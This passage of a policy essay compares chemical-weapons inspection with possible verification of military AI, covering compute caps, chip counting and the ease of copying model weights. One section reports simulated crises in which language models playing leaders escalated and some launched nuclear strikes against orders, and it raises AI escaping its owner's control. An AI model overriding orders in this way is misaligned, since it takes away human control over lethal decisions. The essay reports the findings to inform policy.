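| Inspections that reveal few other secrets | 70% | 56% | 66 | Deal |
| Inspections that reveal many other secrets | 70% | 64% | 70 | No deal: A would attack |
| The same revealing inspections, cut by half | 45% | 59% | 67.5 | No deal, for both reasons |

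The detection needed rises from the first row to the third because a country that inspections have weakened has more to gain from a new weapon. The last row shows that the two sides cannot always compromise, because half the access still reveals too much and no longer catches enough cheating.

In the model, if inspections revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. B could open up until cheating was almost certain to fail, and both sides would share what they saved. Coe and Vaynman also work out a version in which both countries can arm and inspect each other. In that version, no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either country.

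How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the weapon and partly on what else is at the site. Inspectors need more access if the weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring many military bases. A ban on turning that material into bombs would be harder to check, because the work is quick and could take place at any of those bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military sites where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

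An international inspectorate such as the OPCW could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had good reason to distrust the UN inspectors who looked for its banned weapons after the Gulf War of 1991, because the CIA infiltrated their teams while the United States was trying to organise the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Full access could have shown that Iraq had no such weapons, but it would also have shown Saddam's enemies how to reach him. Senior American officials took the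 obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep track. Governments thought limits on aircraft and armies would need inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian to military production and conscripts could quickly fill an army's ranks. In 1932 the British Admiralty objected that inspectors would find out how far its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

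The missile talks of the 1980s show how the trade-off between inspection and secrecy can become less severe. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then decided that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round of talks, American officials proposed regular access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. In 1991, the United States similarly retreated on challenge inspections of chemical weapons.

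Much of this evidence comes from internal government papers, in which officials had less reason to posture than in public. It is still hard to tell a real fear of exposure from a convenient excuse, as the Soviet leaders' view of their own generals illustrates. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but that figure does not measure how often the trade-off prevented agreements elsewhere.

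### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They note that nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart, and they rate each technology on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the objects look like, how people develop them, how armed forces deploy them and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, while many military drones look like commercial ones. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access.

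Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate it separately for military and civilian use. Inspecting a more integrated technology risks revealing more secrets, because the technology sits beside many other things worth hiding. An inspector checking one type of military drone could learn about the weak points of others, or about how many drones a country could build in wartime.

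They apply the ratings to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some ratings changed over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Little integrated | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: inspectors need little access and would reveal little (2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970) | Moderate prospects: access is costly, but states need less of it (16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery) |
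| **Hard to distinguish** | Moderate prospects: states need intrusive inspection but can bear it (6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspection and cannot bear it (5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons) |

Long-range missiles moved from one group to another as they became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 Washington wanted inspectors to check a proposed freeze on missiles, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the military kept its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman instead credit better satellites for the success of those talks. Satellites improved in the same years that missiles and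 space rockets became more distinct, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union also tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. Any spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that close inspection might solve the problem but would reveal too much about other American satellites. Relations between the two countries were also poor for much of this period, but they still reached agreements on missiles in 1979 and 1987.

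States reached agreements on most of the conventional weapons that are easy to distinguish but widely used. They often relied on their own intelligence, as with the battleships, or restricted where and when inspectors could go. Among the six technologies that are hard to distinguish but little integrated, nuclear technology fits the theory best. A country can hide a weapons programme within a reactor programme, so inspectors have to go inside the reactor sites, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft.

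### Why chemical inspection was bearable

Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian chemical technology as hard to tell apart. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colourless liquids. A commercial plant built to make many products can often switch to making ingredients for weapons. A state that wanted to prove it had stopped making chemical weapons would therefore have to let inspectors into its plants.

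They rate the military integration of chemical weapons as low. Armies in the First World War gave gas to specialist units, and chemical weapons never became part of the rest of what armies did. Routine inspectors at Pueblo stayed within the depot's chemical area, so they learned a lot about old mustard shells but very little about how the United States would fight a war.

The isolation of chemical weapons from the rest of the army explains routine inspections better than challenge inspections. Vaynman and Volpe write that the military saw benefits in inspection and few risks, but the American retreat of 1991 suggests this was not true of challenge inspections, which can expose any secrets at the suspected site. If a rival says chemical weapons are hidden in a missile factory, their usual isolation does little to protect the factory's secrets, so managed access became necessary for such cases.

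Inspections could also expose the trade secrets of civilian chemical companies. Chemicals are deeply embedded in the civilian economy, with companies making more than 70,000 substances and supplying almost every other industry. If governments had worried about trade secrets as much as military ones, Vaynman and Volpe's theory would have put the Convention in the "dead zone", where arms control is least likely. They give two reasons why the companies' concerns were manageable. Many governments already inspected chemical plants under domestic law, so companies were used to inspectors. The industry was also mature by the 1990s, so competitors had relatively little to learn from seeing a plant.

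Vaynman and Volpe give biotechnology since 1953 the same ratings as chemical technology. Both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are little integrated in armed forces and highly integrated in the economy. But biotechnology companies had newer secrets than chemical companies and fought harder against inspection. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place biotechnology in the "dead zone", where inspection would reveal too many other secrets, and chemical technology among the cases where inspection is bearable.

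This makes the chemical case weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. The ratings alone did not predict the outcome, because Vaynman and Volpe had to look at the negotiations to decide whether military or commercial secrets mattered more. Commercial secrets also cannot explain much about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, since the boom in genetic engineering began the following year. Vaynman and Volpe accept that other causes mattered there, including the US government's belief that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. The theory is more useful for identifying the obstacles negotiators faced than for predicting whether they would succeed.

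### The prediction about AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument has four steps:

1. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, because any signs of what a system is for are buried in its code.
2. Telling them apart will require deep access, for example to a system's inner workings.
3. AI is likely to spread through both armed forces and the economy, because it improves so many other technologies.
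4. Even limited access could therefore expose other weapons or commercial products, so states will refuse it.

They expect these problems to remain even when governments understand better what military AI can do. They suggest rules on how states use AI instead of limits on what AI states possess, because other countries can observe the effects of an action. They acknowledge that other countries would discover a violation only after the damage. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies, including AI, but cannot limit their development.

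The prediction goes beyond the data, because Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and weapon platforms. They left out components, means of production and "enabling" technologies, such as AI, which improve other weapons without being weapons themselves. In their online appendix, they quickly rate some of these omitted technologies, and they judge semiconductors and high-performance computers to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. But they also warn that counting such cases would exaggerate the theory's success, because states never had much reason to limit these technologies. The lack of a semiconductor treaty is therefore weak evidence about what governments could agree to if they badly wanted to limit military AI.

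The data include cyber weapons and drones, which are closely related to AI, and their record supports the pessimistic view. Still, five episodes in the dead zone are little evidence that the problem is insurmountable, particularly since Vaynman and Volpe say that technology alone does not determine whether states cooperate.

#### Do inspectors have to tell military AI from civilian AI?

Whether inspectors must tell military AI from civilian AI depends on what an agreement limits. They must if it bans a military use of AI but permits the same software in civilian life. If it instead caps the compute that anyone may use to train a model, they don't need to know the model's purpose. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about motor vehicles between the world wars. The great powers could have banned them altogether, which would have been easier to check than a limit on military ones, but they would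 have had to give up civilian cars and lorries. A cap on training would deny the largest models to hospitals and companies as well as armies. The Convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals required giving up much less, because those chemicals have few civilian uses.

A limit on compute would also give inspectors something physical to look for. A large training cluster fills a building with chips and draws a great deal of electricity, so other countries have a fair chance of finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that states could hide data centres or spread the work across several, and that finding one does not reveal its use. Nuclear plants raised the same difficulty. An American official said in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often locate them but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection. Inspectors then went in, which governments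 could accept because the plants held few unrelated secrets. Taking AI out of the dead zone therefore depends on what else inspectors would learn inside a cluster, as well as on whether they can find it.

#### Would deep access be necessary, or enough?

The second step may understate the difficulty for some agreements. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about an AI model's dangers that all experts would accept. If a treaty banned AI models with a certain dangerous ability, inspectors with full access might still disagree about whether a model had it. In Coe and Vaynman's theoretical model, enough openness always exposes a violation, which may not be true for such a treaty.

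Checking a rule about quantities could reveal much less, because inspectors might be able to count chips or check the size of a training run without reading the model's code or data. The factory sensor in the missile treaty worked in the same way, giving inspectors one piece of information and concealing the rest. Vaynman and Volpe's ratings cannot show whether it is technically possible to build a reliable equivalent for a data centre.

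#### How integrated is military AI?

Good evidence supports the third step. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) reports that armed forces are increasingly using AI in weapons, decision support and intelligence. The Stimson Center's *A Critical Juncture* calls AI an enabling technology that speeds up innovation in every sector.

But the rating depends on how broadly one defines the technology. Armies use chemicals widely, including in fuel, explosives and the special resins of advanced weapons. If Vaynman and Volpe had rated chemicals as a whole, military integration would have been high. They rated chemical warfare agents separately because armies kept them apart. Some kinds of military AI might also be kept separate. An army could train large models at a site used for nothing else, and inspecting the hardware there might reveal little about its tanks or submarines. But if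 intelligence analysts, logistics officers and war planners all use one general-purpose model on a classified network, its records could expose something about each of them.

Isolation does not guarantee that a system is safe to inspect. Software that warns a nuclear command centre of incoming missiles may have only one job, but a government is very unlikely to let a rival inspect it, because the inspection could reveal how to fool it.

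Unlike the ageing rockets at Blue Grass, an inspected AI system may itself be a valuable secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training, has most of what is needed to run it. Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with secrets about other weapons, so the risk of exposing the weights is a further reason for caution, even at an isolated training site.

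*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about military inspections in general. It rates inspecting military production sites for especially powerful new weapons as highly feasible within two to four years. But it also expects a lack of political will and the loss of privacy to be large barriers, and doubts that inspectors could reliably look for weapons nobody has yet imagined.

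The prediction is therefore most convincing for an agreement that bans particular military uses of software but allows the same software elsewhere. It is much less convincing for a limit on large training clusters, because inspectors could check such a limit without knowing what each model was for. "Insurmountable" is too strong a word to apply to both kinds of agreement.

### Political uncertainty

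Technology usually changes too slowly to explain sudden policy changes. Missile factories held much the same secrets in 1983, when Moscow was refusing American inspectors, as in 1987, when it admitted them. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) looks for the cause in domestic politics. She has collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and argues that states are more likely to make them when a rival's politics are in flux.

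Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, so it sees no point in negotiating. Then the rival gets a new leader, and the government's estimate falls to 60 per cent. It still expects cheating, but an agreement is now likely enough to succeed to be worth the risk, provided that inspectors can catch a violation early. Vaynman calls this path "risking", and it leads to intrusive inspection. In "hedging", two states that have trusted each other's informal restraint become less sure of it, so they write down the rules and add light monitoring.

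Vaynman's main example of risking is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran. The two leaders signed the treaty that December. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the agreement possible.

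The chemical talks partly fit this account. Moscow accepted challenge inspection in August 1987, also under Gorbachev and a month before the meeting in Miami. But Gorbachev really was more willing to cooperate than his predecessors, so it is hard to separate the effect of American uncertainty from the effect of this change in Soviet policy. The American retreat of 1991 fits less well, because unstable Soviet politics that year should have made strict inspection more attractive to Washington. American officials seem to have cared more about protecting their own secrets than about gaining extra assurance.

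A change of leader in Washington or Beijing could similarly make both governments more willing to discuss inspecting military AI, but a data centre's secrets would still be just as valuable to a rival. The missile negotiations of 1987 may have succeeded only because Moscow had a new leader and the negotiators had a sensor that could check one kind of missile without exposing the others.

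## Do the conditions that made chemical inspection acceptable hold for military AI?

At the end of 2026, most of the conditions that made chemical inspection acceptable do not hold for military AI. Armed forces rely on AI more than they did three years ago, Russia and the United States oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, and deleting a model is much less final than destroying a rocket. Limits on very large training runs come closest to meeting the conditions, because such runs need chips that inspectors could count.

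*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) judges a proposed agreement by its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on whether governments think a weapon's harm outweighs its military value. The harm may be cruel injuries, civilian deaths or instability, such as a temptation to strike first. Feasibility depends on whether governments can agree on a clear limit, keep their own forces within it, check one another's compliance and get enough countries to join.

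It can be hard for a government to keep its own forces within agreed limits. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German crews hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides abandoned their restraint. An autonomous weapon that picked the wrong target could likewise break an agreement against its owner's wishes.

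In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre concluded that a total ban on military AI was unworkable but that states might prohibit some uses. They thought that a weapon was easier to ban before armed forces came to depend on it, and that it was still unclear how armed forces would adopt AI. The chemical case suggests that support from industry and a favourable political moment are also conditions, though Lamberth and Scharre do not list them separately.

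### Three things an agreement could limit

The answers differ according to what an agreement would limit. Three possibilities are:

- the training of very capable models in classified programmes, whether a government or a contractor runs the data centre;
- autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision;
- AI in nuclear command, meaning software that helps a government detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders.

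| Condition | Chemical weapons, about 1992 | Classified training | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the main powers do without it? | Yes | No | No | Only in the launch decision |
| Is there a clear line? | Yes | Yes, if the limit is on compute | No | Only for the launch decision |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Chips, but not models | Drones, but not their software | No |
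| Is destruction final? | Largely | For chips, but not models | Not for software | No |
| Does industry support inspection? | Large firms did | Some firms have proposed it | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Is there an existing norm? | Yes, since 1925 | No | Wide support, but not from Russia or the United States | Some nuclear powers have stated one |
| Is the political moment favourable? | Yes | Not yet | No | Slightly |

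Lamberth and Scharre add that an agreement is easier when it needs fewer countries. Limits on classified training have this advantage because few governments can afford the largest training runs, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover much of the problem. Autonomous weapons are cheaper and more countries can build them, so far more governments would have to join an agreement to limit them.

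### What AI is worth to armed forces

By the early 1990s American commanders thought they could win without chemical weapons, but today's commanders show no sign of thinking they could win without AI. The Pentagon is building a system to link sensors and commanders across all its services, with AI sorting the incoming information. According to Fujimoto and Benz, one of the five priorities in the plan for this system is to connect it to nuclear command.

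Armies also use AI in current wars. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that blamed a targeting failure. According to the investigation, Palantir's Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform the Pentagon uses, had processed old data that still listed the school as a military compound. The case suggests how far the Pentagon already relies on such systems, though it is usually cited to show their danger.

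Fear of other countries' weapons helped to produce the chemical treaty. Military AI provokes the same fear, but the effect has been different. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. William Cohen reasoned similarly about Soviet gas in the 1980s, and supported the treaty only once he thought the United States could do without chemical weapons.

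A weapon's military value does not by itself determine whether states will give it up. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that even the threat of gas helps an attacker, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. Most states gave gas up anyway, but they had other weapons that could do the same job. It is hard to name a substitute for a general-purpose model that helps with intelligence, logistics and cyber operations at once.

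The exception is the decision to launch nuclear weapons. No leader has an obvious reason to hand that decision to software, so governments would give up little by promising not to. They would be much less willing to give up AI that detects missiles sooner or keeps communications working during an attack.

The condition therefore does not hold for classified training and autonomous weapons. That rules out abolition for now, but not every form of inspection, since START inspectors counted missiles that both sides were keeping.

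### Drawing a clear line

The Convention bans or permits a chemical according to its purpose, with its type and quantity as evidence of that purpose. "No gas" was also a simple rule for soldiers. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have held up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. They compare "no AI" to a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialisation", which no army could have defined or kept.

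Rules on autonomous weapons usually try to keep a human in control, but people can comply without exercising much judgement. Suppose an operator has to approve 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The operator makes every decision but has almost no time to notice that a target is really a school. Wan and colleagues believe that something like this happened at Minab, where people under time pressure deferred to the system. If so, requiring human approval would not have saved the children there.

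Governments have not agreed on the wording either. Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and he also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These rules differ, since a drone that destroys one lorry without permission would break the first but perhaps not the second.

A treaty can still use purpose to separate banned weapons from permitted ones. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and does not limit a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. But armies lost little by accepting it, because they may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

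A cap on the compute used to train a model would be much clearer, since it is a number. But the right number changes as the same performance takes less compute, whereas a tonne of sarin is no deadlier now than it was in 1993. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If large models followed the same trend, developers could match today's performance with a sixteenth of the compute after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and argue about it each time.

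The rule that a human must decide to launch nuclear weapons is clear enough to write down, but it does not cover the software used to detect incoming missiles and alert the president. A president with ten minutes to respond may have little choice but to trust the alert.

### Counting the objects

Inspectors at Blue Grass could count rockets and subtract those sent to the destruction plant. In her Hoover Institution essay, Lena Trabucco contrasts those stockpiles with algorithms, which leave few physical traces.

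Chips are the main exception, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a very large model. Controls can therefore miss a few and still work. Lamberth and Scharre call such controls "leaky" but useful, and the same was true of chemical inspection.

Drones can also be counted, but a drone that chooses its own targets may look the same as one that a pilot steers. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms could get around this problem by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they carry, just as Cold War treaties banned some missiles regardless of their warheads. This was more realistic in 2023 than it is now. Russia and Ukraine have since made small armed drones central to how they fight, and neither would easily give up piloted drones to stop autonomous ones.

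Fujimoto and Benz describe how missile inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for software.

Inspectors would have less to count in nuclear command than in any other military use of AI. The AI may run on a few ordinary computers in a government's most secret rooms. Lamberth and Scharre expect that a rival could not observe whether a state was keeping a promise about it.

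### Why deleting a model differs from destroying a munition

Once workers at Blue Grass had drained a rocket and broken down its sarin, that weapon could not be used again. Chemists still knew how to make sarin, but a government that changed its mind would have to rebuild a plant, buy the ingredients and fill new shells. All this takes time, and other governments might notice.

A trained model is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch staff wipe every disk in a data centre and still not know whether somebody had made a copy the week before. With a copy, the government could have the model running again within hours, and it would work exactly as well as the original.

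Inspectors used material balances to look for missing chemicals, but this method would not help them find copies of an AI model, because copying a file uses up no material. An inspector who knows that a laboratory trained one model cannot work out from this how many copies exist.

Deleting a model also leaves in place the code, data and staff that could train it again. Other people may have a copy or an equivalent. In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre reported that freely available equivalents of two well-known OpenAI models had appeared within 15 months, and that a Meta model had leaked online soon after its release.

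The same problem affects software in weapons. If a permitted drone and a banned one differ only in their software, an army can install the banned software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre therefore consider periodic inspection weak unless devices monitor the software continuously or engineers build the limit into the hardware. But with continuous monitoring, an innocent update just before a war could set off an alarm and convince a rival that the agreement had broken down.

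Chips are more like munitions, because a government can shred them in front of witnesses and they are difficult to replace. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote, companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China has been working to end its dependence on those companies, so chips may become easier to replace.

Destroying or monitoring chips would also limit what a government could do with a hidden copy. Lamberth and Scharre argued that compute stops being a good point of control once training ends, because running a model takes far less of it. Their argument is weaker now than in 2023, because developers run models as agents that work for hours, often many at a time. A small server could still run one hidden copy for a team of analysts, but running thousands would require a data centre.

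### The companies

Large American chemical companies helped write the Convention's inspection rules and then lobbied for it. Some AI companies have also favoured outside checks. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects. However, they were thinking mainly of civilian developers, and a company would find it harder to let inspectors into a classified project that belongs to its customer.

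The military is a more important customer for AI companies than it was for chemical firms. Chemical firms sold nearly everything they made to civilians, and the American government no longer wanted nerve agent. Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies lead the development of AI, and that defence contractors have partnered with several of them to put the most advanced models to military use. A company that pressed for inspection could lose those contracts.

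When Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court let the designation stand in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

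A government that sees an American supplier as a risk seems unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. However, an inspector would only examine a model, whereas a supplier might be able to change how it behaves. The Pentagon might also accept a limit in a treaty that bound China, even if it would not accept that limit from a contractor. Still, the dispute gives other companies a reason to keep quiet, and the chemical treaty had no equivalent.

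### The norm

Governments had banned the use of gas in war 68 years before they signed the Convention, but no comparable rule covers the training of powerful models. Governments disagree even about the UN's role in civilian AI. On 25 November 2026, after the United States and the European Union objected, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

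A rule on autonomous weapons has attracted much more support. At the General Assembly, 163 states backed a resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Midway through a conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a treaty, according to the same campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

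That conference was a five-yearly review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that it open negotiations on autonomous weapons. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at two in the morning on the last night, members were still considering a draft to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

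Løvold's employer, Lex International, wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome in much the same way. Members will spend two more years discussing a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the decision a "significant achievement", but left open whether to see the outcome in a positive or negative light.

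The United States and Russia are resisting a ban on autonomous weapons. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a ban on chemical weapons, at least in principle, and argued about how to verify it. Campaigners blame the consensus rule for the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons, but the rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the forum that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention also worked by consensus.

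Wan and colleagues propose bypassing them. In 2007 governments frustrated by the same conventional weapons forum began separate talks on cluster munitions. They set a deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups, and 111 states joined the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since. The treaty also has no inspectors. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make their use disreputable and give later negotiators something to build on, as the Geneva Protocol did for gas, but it would not open any military site to inspectors in the countries that matter most.

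The norm is most advanced for nuclear command. In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the United States promised to keep humans in control, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Since then, pressure has come mostly from countries without such weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for human control over all such weapons and warned about AI in command systems (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

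### The political moment

In September 2026 the presidents of the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview after that meeting, Bessent described their agreement on human involvement. Voice of America (2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", which is broader and vaguer. Neither government has explained how its promise would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

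Inspection needs a written agreement, because inspectors have to know what they are checking. An unwritten promise can be sincere and may lead to further commitments, but inspectors can't work from it. By October 1987 a Soviet diplomat could state how many hours' warning a site would get, who could refuse an inspection and what would happen if they did. Nothing that detailed has come out of the talks between Trump and Xi.

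Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting between Trump and Xi that left disagreements over AI chips unresolved. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in other countries. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

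New arms control agreements with independent verification have become rare. Wan and colleagues studied 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and sorted them by how governments check compliance. Some give an independent body access, some rely on states' own reports, and some only let members raise concerns. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

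One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 with no successor. The two countries had already suspended its inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia stopped taking part in the treaty in 2023. The world's two largest nuclear arsenals therefore have no inspectors, although both governments have decades of experience admitting them.

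The count of zero for the 2000s looks too strict. A 2006 treaty made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone and requires its members to accept IAEA inspections, so the count may depend on how Wan and colleagues treat agreements that use an existing inspectorate. The decline among the great powers is still real.

Wan and colleagues give two explanations of when governments accept inspection. The first is that they trust each other at a time when both sides are vulnerable. The second is that they have much to lose from a rival's secret cheating and no other way to detect it. The second fits the chemical history better, since the United States demanded inspectors because it distrusted the Soviet Union. It also makes an agreement on AI more plausible, because satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. So far, though, no government fears secret cheating enough to open its own sites.

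### The case for optimism

Governments may come to see some military AI as a danger to its owner, and there is already some evidence that they should. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulated crises in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear attack. In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Simulations are very different from real command, but these results might well make a general want to keep such models out of a command post.

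This argument is in one respect stronger for AI than for chemical weapons. A leaking rocket in Kentucky threatened people nearby but not people in Moscow. A very capable AI system that escaped its owner's control could do harm in other countries, so each government would have a reason to care how carefully its rivals worked.

Even so, a government that fears its own weapon can make it safer without telling anyone. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, without Soviet inspection. Danger to the owner leads to inspection only if governments also believe that their rivals will be careless and that inspectors could detect carelessness. Governments would have to be convinced at about the same time, because one that thought the danger exaggerated would see a chance to get ahead.

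An incident could change minds quickly, as Iraq's gas attacks and the Gulf War did in Washington on chemical weapons. Minab is discouraging, because nine months later the deaths of more than 100 children had not produced even a promise to negotiate. But it is only one case, and people can blame the old data, or the officers who trusted it, instead of AI. An accident that killed a great power's own soldiers might have more effect. In the chemical talks, though, negotiators already had a draft treaty and a Soviet offer of inspection when the shock came. Trabucco argues that lawyers should not wait for a catastrophe before writing rules for AI, and the chemical history supports this.

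Chemical inspection looked very unlikely in 1984, but three years later the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at any site. That is a reason to doubt confident predictions that governments will never open their military AI programmes to inspection. But people remember the chemical case because it succeeded. Inspection of biological weapons also looked unlikely, and governments still have not agreed to it.

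The chemical negotiators had other advantages in 1984. They had been talking for about fifteen years, the Soviet Union had already agreed to some inspection of destruction, and the two sides broadly agreed on what a chemical weapon was. No major military power is known to have offered to let foreigners inspect its AI. A new leader or a bad accident could change that within a year or two, and companies might then find it safer to speak up. But models would be no harder to copy, so the optimists' case is strongest for an agreement that limits chips rather than models.

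## What would a chemical-style inspection of a military AI site look like?

Suppose two rival countries agree to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, including runs in classified programmes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses such an agreement between the United States and China as a test case. Both sides could keep developing AI, but each would get early warning of what the other was training. An undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation.

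An agreement on military AI could use most of the chemical system's procedures, including declarations, routine visits and short-notice inspections. But chemical inspectors look for banned objects, while AI inspectors might find only permitted chips that had earlier been used for a banned computation.

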